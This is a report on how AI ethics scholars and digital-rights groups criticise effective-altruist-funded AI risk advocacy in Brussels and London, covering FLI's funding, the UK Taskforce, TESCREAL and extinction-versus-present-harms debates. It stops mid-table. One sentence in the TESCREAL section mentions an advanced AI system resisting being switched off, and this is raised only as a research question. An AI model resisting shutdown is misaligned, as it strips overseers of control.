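# How AI ethics scholars and digital-rights groups criticize AI risk advocacy funded by effective altruists in Europe

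## Who funds AI risk advocacy in Brussels and London, and who objects?

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the first broad law on artificial intelligence from a major regulator. Technology companies and fundamental-rights organisations lobbied on the text. A newer kind of group arrived in Brussels the same year to campaign about the catastrophes, including human extinction, that more powerful AI might cause. Many of these AI risk groups depend on money from effective altruists, and the best known depends on donations from a few technology billionaires. In London, researchers with similar backers joined the government's AI safety body in 2023. AI ethics scholars and digital-rights groups have criticised the funding, ideas and policy effects of this advocacy.

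Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to do the most good. It grew up around global health charities, and many of its members still give mainly to those. Others moved towards longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in present decisions. This view easily leads to concern about AI as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as under a worldwide tyranny that never ended. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million would save a million lives on average, and few other uses of a grant do as well by that calculation. Someone who expects dangerous systems within ten years can also worry about AI without being a longtermist, out of fear for people alive now.

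### The AI risk groups and their donors

EA money comes from at least two sources, though critics often speak of it as a single thing. One is Open Philanthropy, the movement's main grantmaker, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Nearly all the criticism predates the change and uses the old name. Most of Open Philanthropy's funds come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In Britain it has paid for academic research on AI safety and for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began in Oxford.

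The other source of money is the circle of donors around the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune at Skype, founded it in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. Fortune (2020) reported that Tallinn also co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and gave money to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. Elon Musk supplied the Future of Life Institute's seed money for research grants, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made it rich with a gift in 2021. The two sources of money overlap only slightly. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry lists $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy, about 1/350 of Buterin's gift.

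The institute opened its Brussels work in May 2021 with two people, Mark Brakel and Risto Uuk. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in January 2022, they gave their priorities as a stronger AI Act and a treaty on autonomous weapons, and complained that very few people in Brussels worked on the longer-term issues. They said the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, were also starting to contribute. The Future Society, an American non-profit in the same field with a Brussels presence, declared the equivalent of only two full-time lobbyists, according to LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024).

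### The critics

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until her disputed exit in 2020 and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. She and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the pursuit of human-level AI to a bundle of ideologies that includes EA and longtermism. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote with Gebru the 2021 paper that called large language models "stochastic parrots". European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a network of organisations that defend rights online. Access Now is an international digital-rights group that lobbies in Brussels. The Berlin-based group AlgorithmWatch investigates automated decisions and their effects on people.

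Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that researches corporate lobbying, often appears on the same list but fits poorly there, because its investigation of lobbying on the AI Act criticises Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. That investigation, *Byte by byte*, even quotes The Future Society with approval on companies that warn of great dangers while racing to build more dangerous models. In a more recent analysis, summarised in Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*, the Observatory and the German group LobbyControl blame large technology firms for the Commission's plan to reopen its digital laws.

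The most specific documents on the funding come from the European AI & Society Fund, writing about Brussels, and The Citizens, writing about London.

### Who speaks for civil society?

The European AI & Society Fund pools contributions from foundations and passes them on to organisations that work on AI and rights. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?*, the Fund's June 2023 review of the field, objects that many policymakers will take the institute's well-publicised position for the "civil society view". The Fund points out that the institute presents itself as a civil society organisation and attends many of the same policy meetings as the Fund's grantees. Yet the Fund considers the letter's signatories to be largely people whom policymakers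 already hear through industry or influential academics. It argues that organisations working on fundamental rights, social justice and affected communities lose their chance to be heard when policymakers miss this difference.

The premise has some support, since Brakel and Uuk themselves described the institute as "civil society champion" of the AI recommendations in a United Nations roadmap, a role it shared with the governments of France and Finland. The rest of the argument is a prediction, and the Fund names no official who made the mistake. The institute was also less of an outsider than the review suggests. Brakel and Uuk reported that they coordinated with other technology NGOs in Brussels and had backed an EDRi statement on the AI Act that dealt at length with discrimination. They argued that work on present and future problems could go "hand in hand".

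The Fund adds that the institute "is largely funded by Elon Musk's foundation", which was out of date. The claim came from press coverage of the pause letter, which cited the institute's entry in the EU Transparency Register (number 787064543128-10) and named the Musk Foundation as its main funder. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative American think tank, also lists the Musk Foundation in its *Future of Life Institute* profile, along with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the EA group Founders Pledge. But the same profile puts Buterin's donation at $665.8 million, and judging by the institute's yearly totals, other donors can have given only a small share. The figures below up to 2024 come from ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which collects the institute's American tax filings. Those for 2025 come from the institute's audited accounts, published as *Financial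 Statements*.

| Year | Donations received | Main donor, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2020 | $13.5 million in all | Musk gave the seed money |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | Vitalik Buterin |
| 2022 | $21,898 | – |
| 2023 | $4.9 million | – |
| 2024 | $21.1 million | – |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | Lightcone Foundation |

Even if Musk gave every dollar before 2021, and every dollar from then to the end of 2022 that Buterin did not give, his share would be about $18 million of $684 million, or less than 3 per cent. The description may well have been accurate before 2021.

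The Future of Life Institute lost or gave away much of Buterin's money. Its *Statements of Financial Position* for 2022 and 2023 record investment losses of $150.8 million in 2022 and $372.7 million in grants to other charities, which left $11.6 million at the end of that year. The Lightcone Foundation, whose board includes the institute's executive director, gave the institute $45.2 million in 2025, and a single donor supplied 99 per cent of that year's revenue. The institute's current *Finances* page, however, says that it did limited fundraising in 2025 and covered the gap from "funds functioning as an endowment". An older edition of the page put income from individual and new donors in 2024 at $85,000, while the institute told the tax authorities that it had received $21.1 million in contributions that year. Lightcone most likely holds what remains of Buterin's gift and pays it out year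 by year, though the accounts do not trace the money that far. The institute's entry in the German parliament's lobby register, the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), lists Lightcone as the only large donor and does not name any person behind it.

The Fund named the wrong billionaire, but its point about representation still holds because it concerns who the Future of Life Institute speaks for, and a gift from Buterin gives affected communities no more of a voice than a gift from Musk. The correction matters more for a different suspicion, that the institute serves the interests of a man who owns an AI company. The institute now refuses money from any company that is trying to build artificial general intelligence, and includes Musk's among them. It says that Buterin has no role in its decisions. Tallinn is a harder case because he is a past donor, one of five directors,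 and an investor who led the first large funding round of the AI company Anthropic in 2021. The institute wrote on the older page that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of Jaan Tallinn"; it now adds that he is bound by the same conflict-of-interest policy as every other director. It also says in the *About us* text on its AI Act website that it "works closely with leading AI developers" when it prepares its positions, which could mean technical research or closeness to industry.

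### What the two sides spend

Corporate Europe Observatory put the technology sector's yearly lobbying budget in Brussels at €113 million in 2023, up from €97 million in 2021. By 2025 it had reached €151 million, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time high*. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* that Meta spent €10 million and Microsoft and Apple spent €7 million each.

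The register is much less useful for AI risk groups. According to LobbyFacts, organisations that declare themselves non-commercial have not had to give a lobbying budget since September 2021. The Future Society gave none. National registers can be just as uninformative. The Future of Life Institute declared that it spent zero euros on lobbying in Germany for 2025, though its entry names three people who lobby there on its behalf.

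The institute's accounts give only an upper limit on its lobbying spending in Brussels. In 2023 it spent about $6.5 million worldwide on everything except grants, including its American work and office costs. Even if all of that had gone to lobbying in Brussels, it would have been little more than 5 per cent of what the technology sector declared. The same calculation for 2025, when the institute's own spending had tripled to $19.5 million, gives about 11 per cent. Its real lobbying costs in Brussels must be far lower. These figures leave out grants to other organisations, some of which may also lobby, so they understate the reach of the institute's donors. Even so, the technology companies spend far more than the other groups.

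Critics see an imbalance between the institute and the digital-rights groups, and the grant figures support them. The institute gave away $26.7 million in 2025, while the European AI & Society Fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

Defenders of the AI risk groups can reply that their critics also depend on a few rich foundations. According to the Fund's own review, it drew on 14 foundations to support 30 organisations in 2023, and two thirds of those organisations also took money directly from at least one of the 14. The review describes a "heavy reliance" on three funders: the Bosch foundation, Luminate and the Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded. Several grantees worried because some of these foundations were rethinking their strategies. Luminate belongs to the philanthropic group of eBay founder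 Pierre Omidyar, so technology money also pays for digital-rights work. The Fund openly acknowledges this. It complains that new technology philanthropists rarely work with established European foundations, but names Omidyar Network and Luminate as exceptions. The Fund's more recent partners include Omidyar's group and the Hewlett Foundation, which grew from the Hewlett-Packard fortune.

The reply answers the argument that a technology fortune taints whatever it funds. It is weaker against the Fund's own complaint about control, which is that technology philanthropy tends to have more direction from the founder and fewer governance mechanisms. The two sides also differ in how concentrated their funding is. The Fund's grantees listed 41 philanthropic funders between them, and only one grantee reported accepting corporate donations, while the institute took nearly all its 2025 revenue from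 one source. However, this compares a whole field with a single organisation, and some small rights groups probably depend on one foundation almost as heavily.

### London: the Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In Britain, the money reached policy through appointments instead. In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to test the most capable AI models and help prepare the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. In October The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, published a dossier on four people connected with the taskforce.

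Two of the four had close ties to EA donors. The dossier lists $1.25 million for David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, from Open Philanthropy in two grants and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which distributes mainly Tallinn's money). Two smaller funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Foundation Fund, gave $200,000 and $10,000, bringing the total to $2.34 million. Krueger had also helped secure a $2.4 million Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Byline Times' published article, *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*, described the $2.34 million as money Krueger had "personally received". That wording is misleading if these were research grants, which normally pay for students and computing through a university.

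In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, which then employed Paul Christiano. Christiano was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and shared a home with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023, Karnofsky was advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which had become a partner of the Taskforce. These ties are closer than Krueger's, since the same few people appear as funder, adviser and recipient. Open Philanthropy had disclosed the relationship itself, on the page the dossier links to for the 2017 grant.

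The other two people had ties to industry. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board and Sunak's joint representative for the summit, had co-founded the investment firm Entrepreneur First. Its investors included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two founders of the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, had founded Mila, which received $10 million from Google in three rounds starting in 2016. The dossier contains no complaint about EA money in either case, although Mila had also taken the Open Philanthropy grant that Krueger helped to secure.

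From these ties The Citizens concluded that the "combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy" explained why the summit would discuss distant dangers. The evidence in its dossier does not establish this. A grant shows that a funder wanted certain work done and that the recipient has some reason to keep the funder happy, but not that the money changed the recipient's views. EA donors appear to have chosen Krueger and Christiano because they already worried about advanced AI. A more plausible charge is that years of grants enlarge one school of thought, so a minister looking for experts finds many from that school. Testing this would require knowing who else the government considered and who drew up the agenda. The Citizens had neither piece of information, and the department did not answer its questions. National security could also explain the summit's focus, since the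 advisory board had a seat for the intelligence agency GCHQ and Clifford later explained the focus largely by citing cyber-attacks and biological weapons.

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the campaign group Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity, a closed event with too much speculation about remote existential risks and too little room for the workers and communities whom AI already affects. They were angry mostly at the companies that would help shape the rules for their own products. They did not target EA donors, so the letter is more about priorities than funding.

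The government gave its fullest answer a week after the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, told the witnesses that some organisations had felt left out. Emran Mian, a senior official at the department, said that the split between civil society groups worried about the present and technical bodies or companies worried about extinction was "massively oversold", and pointed to the published list of civil society guests. Clifford said that he counted bias as a safety risk, and that a summit session had included a demonstration in which an AI model gave less ambitious advice to users who seemed to be working class.

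That refutes the claim that the summit ignored present harms, but it answers the letter's complaint about participation less well. Asked about outside bodies, Mian mentioned a research institute (the Alan Turing Institute) and discussions with two national academies (the Royal Society and the British Academy) and a trade association (techUK). None of them represents people who have lost a job or been refused a loan because of an algorithm. Clifford also conceded that the summit had concentrated on catastrophic risk, and that governments still disagreed over whether bias and unequal economic effects should count as safety questions.

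At the same hearing, Butler asked Clifford why he was not going to work for the new AI Safety Institute, the Taskforce's successor. Clifford said he had "patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders". In 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. Tom Darling, who runs a campaign for a fair AI transition, attacked the move in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI Strategy*. Clifford was then chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder with £800 million to hand out, and at first planned to stay on and stand aside only from matters that concerned Anthropic. After a backlash he announced that he would step down, though he said nobody had asked him to resign, and that he would remain as interim chair for six months. Darling worries that during those months an Anthropic executive could see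 confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy.

Sunak has gone to work for Anthropic as well. The company's early investors included both Tallinn and Moskovitz, so critics of EA influence and critics of corporate influence can both cite the episode. It is weak evidence about 2023, because a job taken three years later cannot show what Clifford intended when he helped plan the summit. It is better evidence for Darling's proposal of a statutory cooling-off period before AI policymakers can join the companies their policy covers.

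## What is the TESCREAL argument, and does it hold?

The complaints about Brussels and London concern money and access, so someone could accept all of them and still believe that AI might kill everyone. Gebru and Torres object to the ideas behind the advocacy. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies that they think drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

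The acronym began as shorthand. Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 event, that the two were drafting a paper and kept having to list the overlapping affiliations of people such as Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The letters stand for:

- Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically
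- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement, which formed around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that a sufficiently intelligent machine will keep improving itself until it far surpasses us
- Cosmism, which in its modern form adds the colonisation of space and the re-engineering of the universe
- Rationalism, here meaning an online community around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that tries to improve how people reason
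- Effective Altruism, which Torres describes as rationalists turning from reasoning to morality
- Longtermism, which in Torres's view binds the themes of the others into a single picture of the future

### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They first argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific job against that job's requirements, but nobody can write the tests for a system meant to do everything. AGI also has no settled meaning. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which depends on what employers pay for.

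The paper uses history to explain why so many researchers treat AGI as an obvious goal. Jaiswal (2025) summarised that history for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The early eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton, tried to control who had children. A second wave of eugenics emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two periods. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote in 1957 that humanity could "transcend itself", and he became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later, according to Globaia.

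The link from transhumanism to AGI runs through particular people. Ben Goertzel, who gave AGI its name, also wrote a Cosmist manifesto. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave talks at the Singularity Summit and received $100,000 from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence after finishing his doctoral thesis. Torres gave these details about Legg in an interview with Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*

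The paper finds that the movements share more than their origins. Jaiswal lists overlapping membership, a belief that AGI will bring either utopia or apocalypse, and discriminatory attitudes. The evidence for discriminatory attitudes includes a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, an American author known for claims about race and intelligence. The movements also share rich backers, among them Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Musk.

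Finally, Gebru and Torres argue that companies that present AGI as a safety problem can call themselves safety organisations while they exploit workers, use enormous amounts of energy and sell products that nobody has properly tested. They conclude that researchers should work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols.

The engineering argument does not depend on the history. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also objects to AGI as a goal, because researchers disagree about what it is and the concept has mired the field in controversy. But the claim that nobody can test a general system is too strong. Testers cannot show that such a system is safe for every use, but they can look for particular dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and Britain's Taskforce existed to do such work. The argument also leads to a position close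 to that of the people it is used against. If nobody can show that AGI would be safe, an obvious response is to stop building it, and the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause. Torres also supports a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one, as the essayist Ozy Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*.

### Does an idea's origin matter?

In *Against TESCREALISM*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog complains that Gebru and Torres treat eugenics as contagious, reasoning that would make anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather a eugenicist. The blogger adds that EA comes from the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and before them Peter Singer, and considers none of them eugenicists. (Torres disputes this in Singer's case, citing a 1980s book that defends infanticide for some disabled babies.) *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the EA Forum, applies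 the same method to the critics and traces their rhetoric to twentieth-century arguments about Christian beliefs on the millennium, so if ancestry could discredit a view, it would count against Gebru and Torres's view too.

In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) gives a different history of EA that ties it more closely to AI circles. Yudkowsky wrote about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill named their movement. Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. These dates show that the founders knew people who worried about AGI, but not that they got their case for global health charity from those people. That case is usually credited to an argument Singer published in 1972.

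A better reply for Gebru and Torres is that their paper is about why people want AGI. The movement's history is reasonable evidence about motives, though not about whether AGI is possible or dangerous. Torres also does not treat a historical link to eugenics as decisive in every case, and told Sirius that changing inherited genes to prevent horrific diseases could be permissible in some circumstances.

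According to *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), some AI ethics researchers go further and argue that these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The history cannot support that conclusion, because Huxley's presidency is not evidence about technical questions such as whether an advanced AI system would resist being switched off.

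Even if the TESCREAL argument is read only as an account of motives, the evidence for it is uneven. The ties between transhumanists and the first AGI companies are well documented. The claim that racism and ableism remain widespread rests largely on a collection of quotations that Torres began by looking for the most shocking examples. These quotations can show that some prominent members hold offensive views, but showing that such views are unusually common would require a similar search of other academic fields or technology companies. Torres also grants that the expectation of profit helps drive the AGI race, and the paper gives no way to tell how much of the race would remain without the ideology.

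### Who belongs in the bundle?

The TESCREAL label covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to wipe out humanity. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, thinks people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of sick and starving people it could have saved. Brennan still finds the label somewhat useful because both men assume that AI will largely decide the future and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly share assumptions about democracy.

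Torres replies that the two camps differ mainly over the probability that AGI will kill everyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". This fairly describes what they hope for, but it is a poor guide to their lobbying, because whether someone wants a stricter law or none depends on how great they think the risk is. An official in Brussels could not predict from the label "TESCREAList" alone which amendment a lobbyist would support.

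The movements also vary internally. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who discussed the acronym again on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), argue that each philosophy has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) warns that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. In the interview with Sirius, Torres accepted that the movements vary, but said that the label is meant to capture the techno-utopian vision and "gesture at the worst aspects", which have become the most influential. Hughes, a democratic socialist, has had little influence compared with Bostrom. That may be true, but a label designed to pick out the worst of a movement is not evidence that the movement is bad.

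Some people who warn of catastrophe do not fit the label. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, had not belonged to the bundle. She suggested that Bengio changed his mind after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and connected Hinton's views with his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She may be right about who influenced them, but if every convert is treated as proof of the ideology's reach, such cases can't count against the theory. Her explanation also doesn't address the reasons that Bengio and Hinton give for their concern.

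The paper concedes that not everyone working towards AGI holds these beliefs, and Torres has said that altruists who care only about poverty or animals do not count as TESCREALists. These concessions make the argument more accurate but less useful against any particular organisation, because a critic still has to show what that organisation believes. *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, another EA Forum post, makes a similar distinction, accepting many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom but arguing that they do not apply to newer versions of longtermism, such as Ord's.

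The label soon spread to people with different politics. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reported that Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. In December 2023 the British online magazine Spiked used the label to attack Westminster in *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?*. Orlowski (2023) claimed there that "weirdos" funded by billionaires had recruited politicians into a cult, while potholes and hospital waiting lists grew. He credits Gebru and Torres with the term but never mentions eugenics. He also mocks new AI regulation and complains that nobody in Westminster may question "existential" climate change. The three share little beyond an opponent, since Gebru wants stricter rules on data and labour, and Torres considers climate change a grave threat to civilisation.

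Scholars still use the argument in its original form. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws on it to claim that the humanity that AI safety promises to save excludes Black and marginalised people.

### AlgorithmWatch's case without the history

In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) that criticises EA and longtermism without mentioning eugenics. They say that they take long-term risks seriously and share the aim of using evidence to do good, but they fault longtermists' reasoning about AI for technological determinism, false precision and an illusion of neutrality.

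Technological determinism means treating AGI as something that will arrive whatever anyone decides. The paper quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said his company was confident it knew how to build AGI. It also cites MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse, who argue that business could go on as usual only if current trends stopped. Once governments accept such forecasts, they ask how to align AGI with human values and stop asking whether anyone should build it. Torres's own past supports the point, since a belief that the technology was inevitable helped turn Torres from a critic of transhumanism into a supporter. But the charge does not fit the Future of Life Institute, which the paper names among the influential organisations. The institute campaigns for a pause, so it clearly thinks that people can choose.

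The complaint about false precision concerns probabilities. No one can observe a thousand civilisations that built AGI and count the survivors, so the available figures are personal judgements, often from surveys of AI researchers. Loi and colleagues mention one estimate of about 5 per cent for an existential catastrophe by 2070, and note that researchers themselves describe such numbers as subjective and highly unstable. They also suspect a bias towards simple causes. Violations of human rights could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy might fail to cooperate against some later threat to humanity, yet longtermists give this route much less attention than misaligned AI. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that this suspicion needs empirical research. A longtermist could also accept the point and spend more on democracy without giving up longtermism.

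These uncertain probabilities matter so much because the argument multiplies them by huge numbers of future people. If a trillion people might live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million counts as saving a million lives. Only 8,000 of those, on average, are among the roughly eight billion people alive today. More than 99 per cent of the value comes from people who do not exist yet, and anyone who assumes a larger future can make the total as large as they like. Bostrom's version, which Torres set out in a Truthdig article that Sirius quotes, assumes a 1 per cent chance of 10<sup>52</sup> digital lives and a cut in risk of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. Bostrom values that cut at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10<sup>20</sup>, but multiplying the reported figures gives 10<sup>30</sup>, ten billion times more. The discrepancy makes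 no difference to the conclusion, which is a good reason to distrust the method.

The illusion of neutrality comes from the same calculation. A plan to prevent extinction looks impartial because almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but the calculation has no natural place for rights. On many moral views, no amount of benefit to other people can outweigh a right such as the right not to suffer discrimination. *Eigenism* (2026) quotes a 2019 paper in which MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves openly state the longtermist view that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers". Loi and colleagues conclude that work on present and long-term risks cannot be combined on equal terms while one side uses a method that always overrides the other.

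In practice the method overrides much less than that. Brennan points out that philosophers sympathetic to longtermism usually treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve, and that Open Philanthropy divides its money between present and future people. Brennan also admits that effective altruists struggle to give a principle for when they stop following such arguments. AlgorithmWatch is therefore right about the theory, but it cannot infer from the theory how every AI risk group behaves.

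The more important reply concerns only people alive today. If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone within 30 years, the expected loss would be 80 million of today's eight billion people. A policy that removed a tenth of that danger would save eight million lives on average. Brennan observes that most people who worry about advanced AI expect it well before 2100, and argues that their real disagreement with Torres is about facts.

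This reply addresses the multiplication but leaves the 1 per cent as uncertain as before. A government that ignores the danger is also relying on a guess, however. AlgorithmWatch does not ask governments to ignore it, and even says it is appropriate for AI companies to test whether their models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The remaining dispute is over how much attention and money each risk deserves.

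The position paper contains little about political influence in Europe. Its one detailed case is from the United States, where an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. For the EU, the paper offers a comparison with an adviser to a member of the European Parliament and cites the European AI & Society Fund's review.

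### A wider objection to effective altruism

AlgorithmWatch would accept quantitative methods that left room for justice and autonomy, but Crary objects to EA's whole approach to doing good. In her account, EA combines mainstream economics with a moral theory that seeks the largest measurable benefit, so donors take the existing economy for granted and look for the best returns within it. They then overlook injustices that can only be seen by studying the history of the institutions behind them. A charity can count the deaths that mosquito nets prevent, for example, but has no comparable figure for a movement that changes who owns the land. Wealthy donors can also see themselves as great altruists without asking how they became wealthy.

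Crary's criticism of longtermism is narrower. She argues that it relies on adding up total wellbeing, which leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that an enormous population with barely tolerable lives would be better than a much smaller one that lives well. This is a serious problem for anyone who only maximises the total. But Torres, also a critic of the movement, says that one can be a longtermist without being a utilitarian, and some people who fear AI reject the conclusion. Crary also doubts that language models will ever become agents, because agency requires being able to step back from an impulse and question it. Companies already use such models to carry out long software projects with little supervision, and a system working this way could do great damage whether or not it meets her definition.

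Crary's objection to EA's approach is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on any forecast about AI. An effective altruist can answer that a bed net protects the child who sleeps under it regardless of the region's history, and that a benefit nobody can measure may not exist. In her talk, Crary gives donors no way to choose between the net and the land movement, but she does give a reason to doubt that donors should make that choice.

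## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms and help the industry?

Critics also object to the effects of warning about extinction, whatever philosophy lies behind the warning. They make two claims, often together. The diversion claim is that these warnings take attention, money and lawmakers' time from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. The industry-benefit claim is that they strengthen the leading AI companies. Either claim could be true without the other. A government might neglect biased welfare software while drafting a safety law that the companies oppose, or it might protect welfare claimants well and still let the companies write their own safety rules.

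### The pause letter and the reply

The argument became prominent in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if AI labs did not act quickly. It warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace people, and the first work cited in its notes was the "stochastic parrots" paper by Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

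On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and two colleagues (2023) published a reply to the open letter calling for a pause on AI development. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*). They said the letter ignored three harms already under way: companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale, synthetic media reproduce oppression and pollute public information, and power is becoming concentrated in a few hands. They also argued that talk of powerful digital minds hides who is responsible, because people who imagine that a machine has a will of its own may blame it for what its builders did. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility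 for what their products generate.

The complaint that the letter ignored these harms is partly unfair. The letter asks whether machines should "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", says that unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions, and calls for liability when AI causes harm. But it does not mention the workers who filter a model's output or the artists whose work companies took to train it.

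That August, Scientific American published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* by Bender and Alex Hanna, the research director at Gebru's institute. They argued that talk of extinction both diverts attention from present harms and helps the industry. Their examples of harm include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and management software that subjects workers to wage theft. They accused corporate laboratories of publishing pseudoscience that would "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", and called the voluntary pledges that AI companies had just made to President Biden "toothless".

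In *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) accused the AI field of hype throughout its history. An extract, *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, begins with the 1956 workshop for which John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence", partly to keep out the pioneer of a neighbouring field. Bender has not changed her position since, and Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products are part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power".

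### Do the warnings make people care less about present harms?

Talk of extinction could divert public opinion, funding or lawmakers' work from present harms, and the best evidence concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

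Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
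| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

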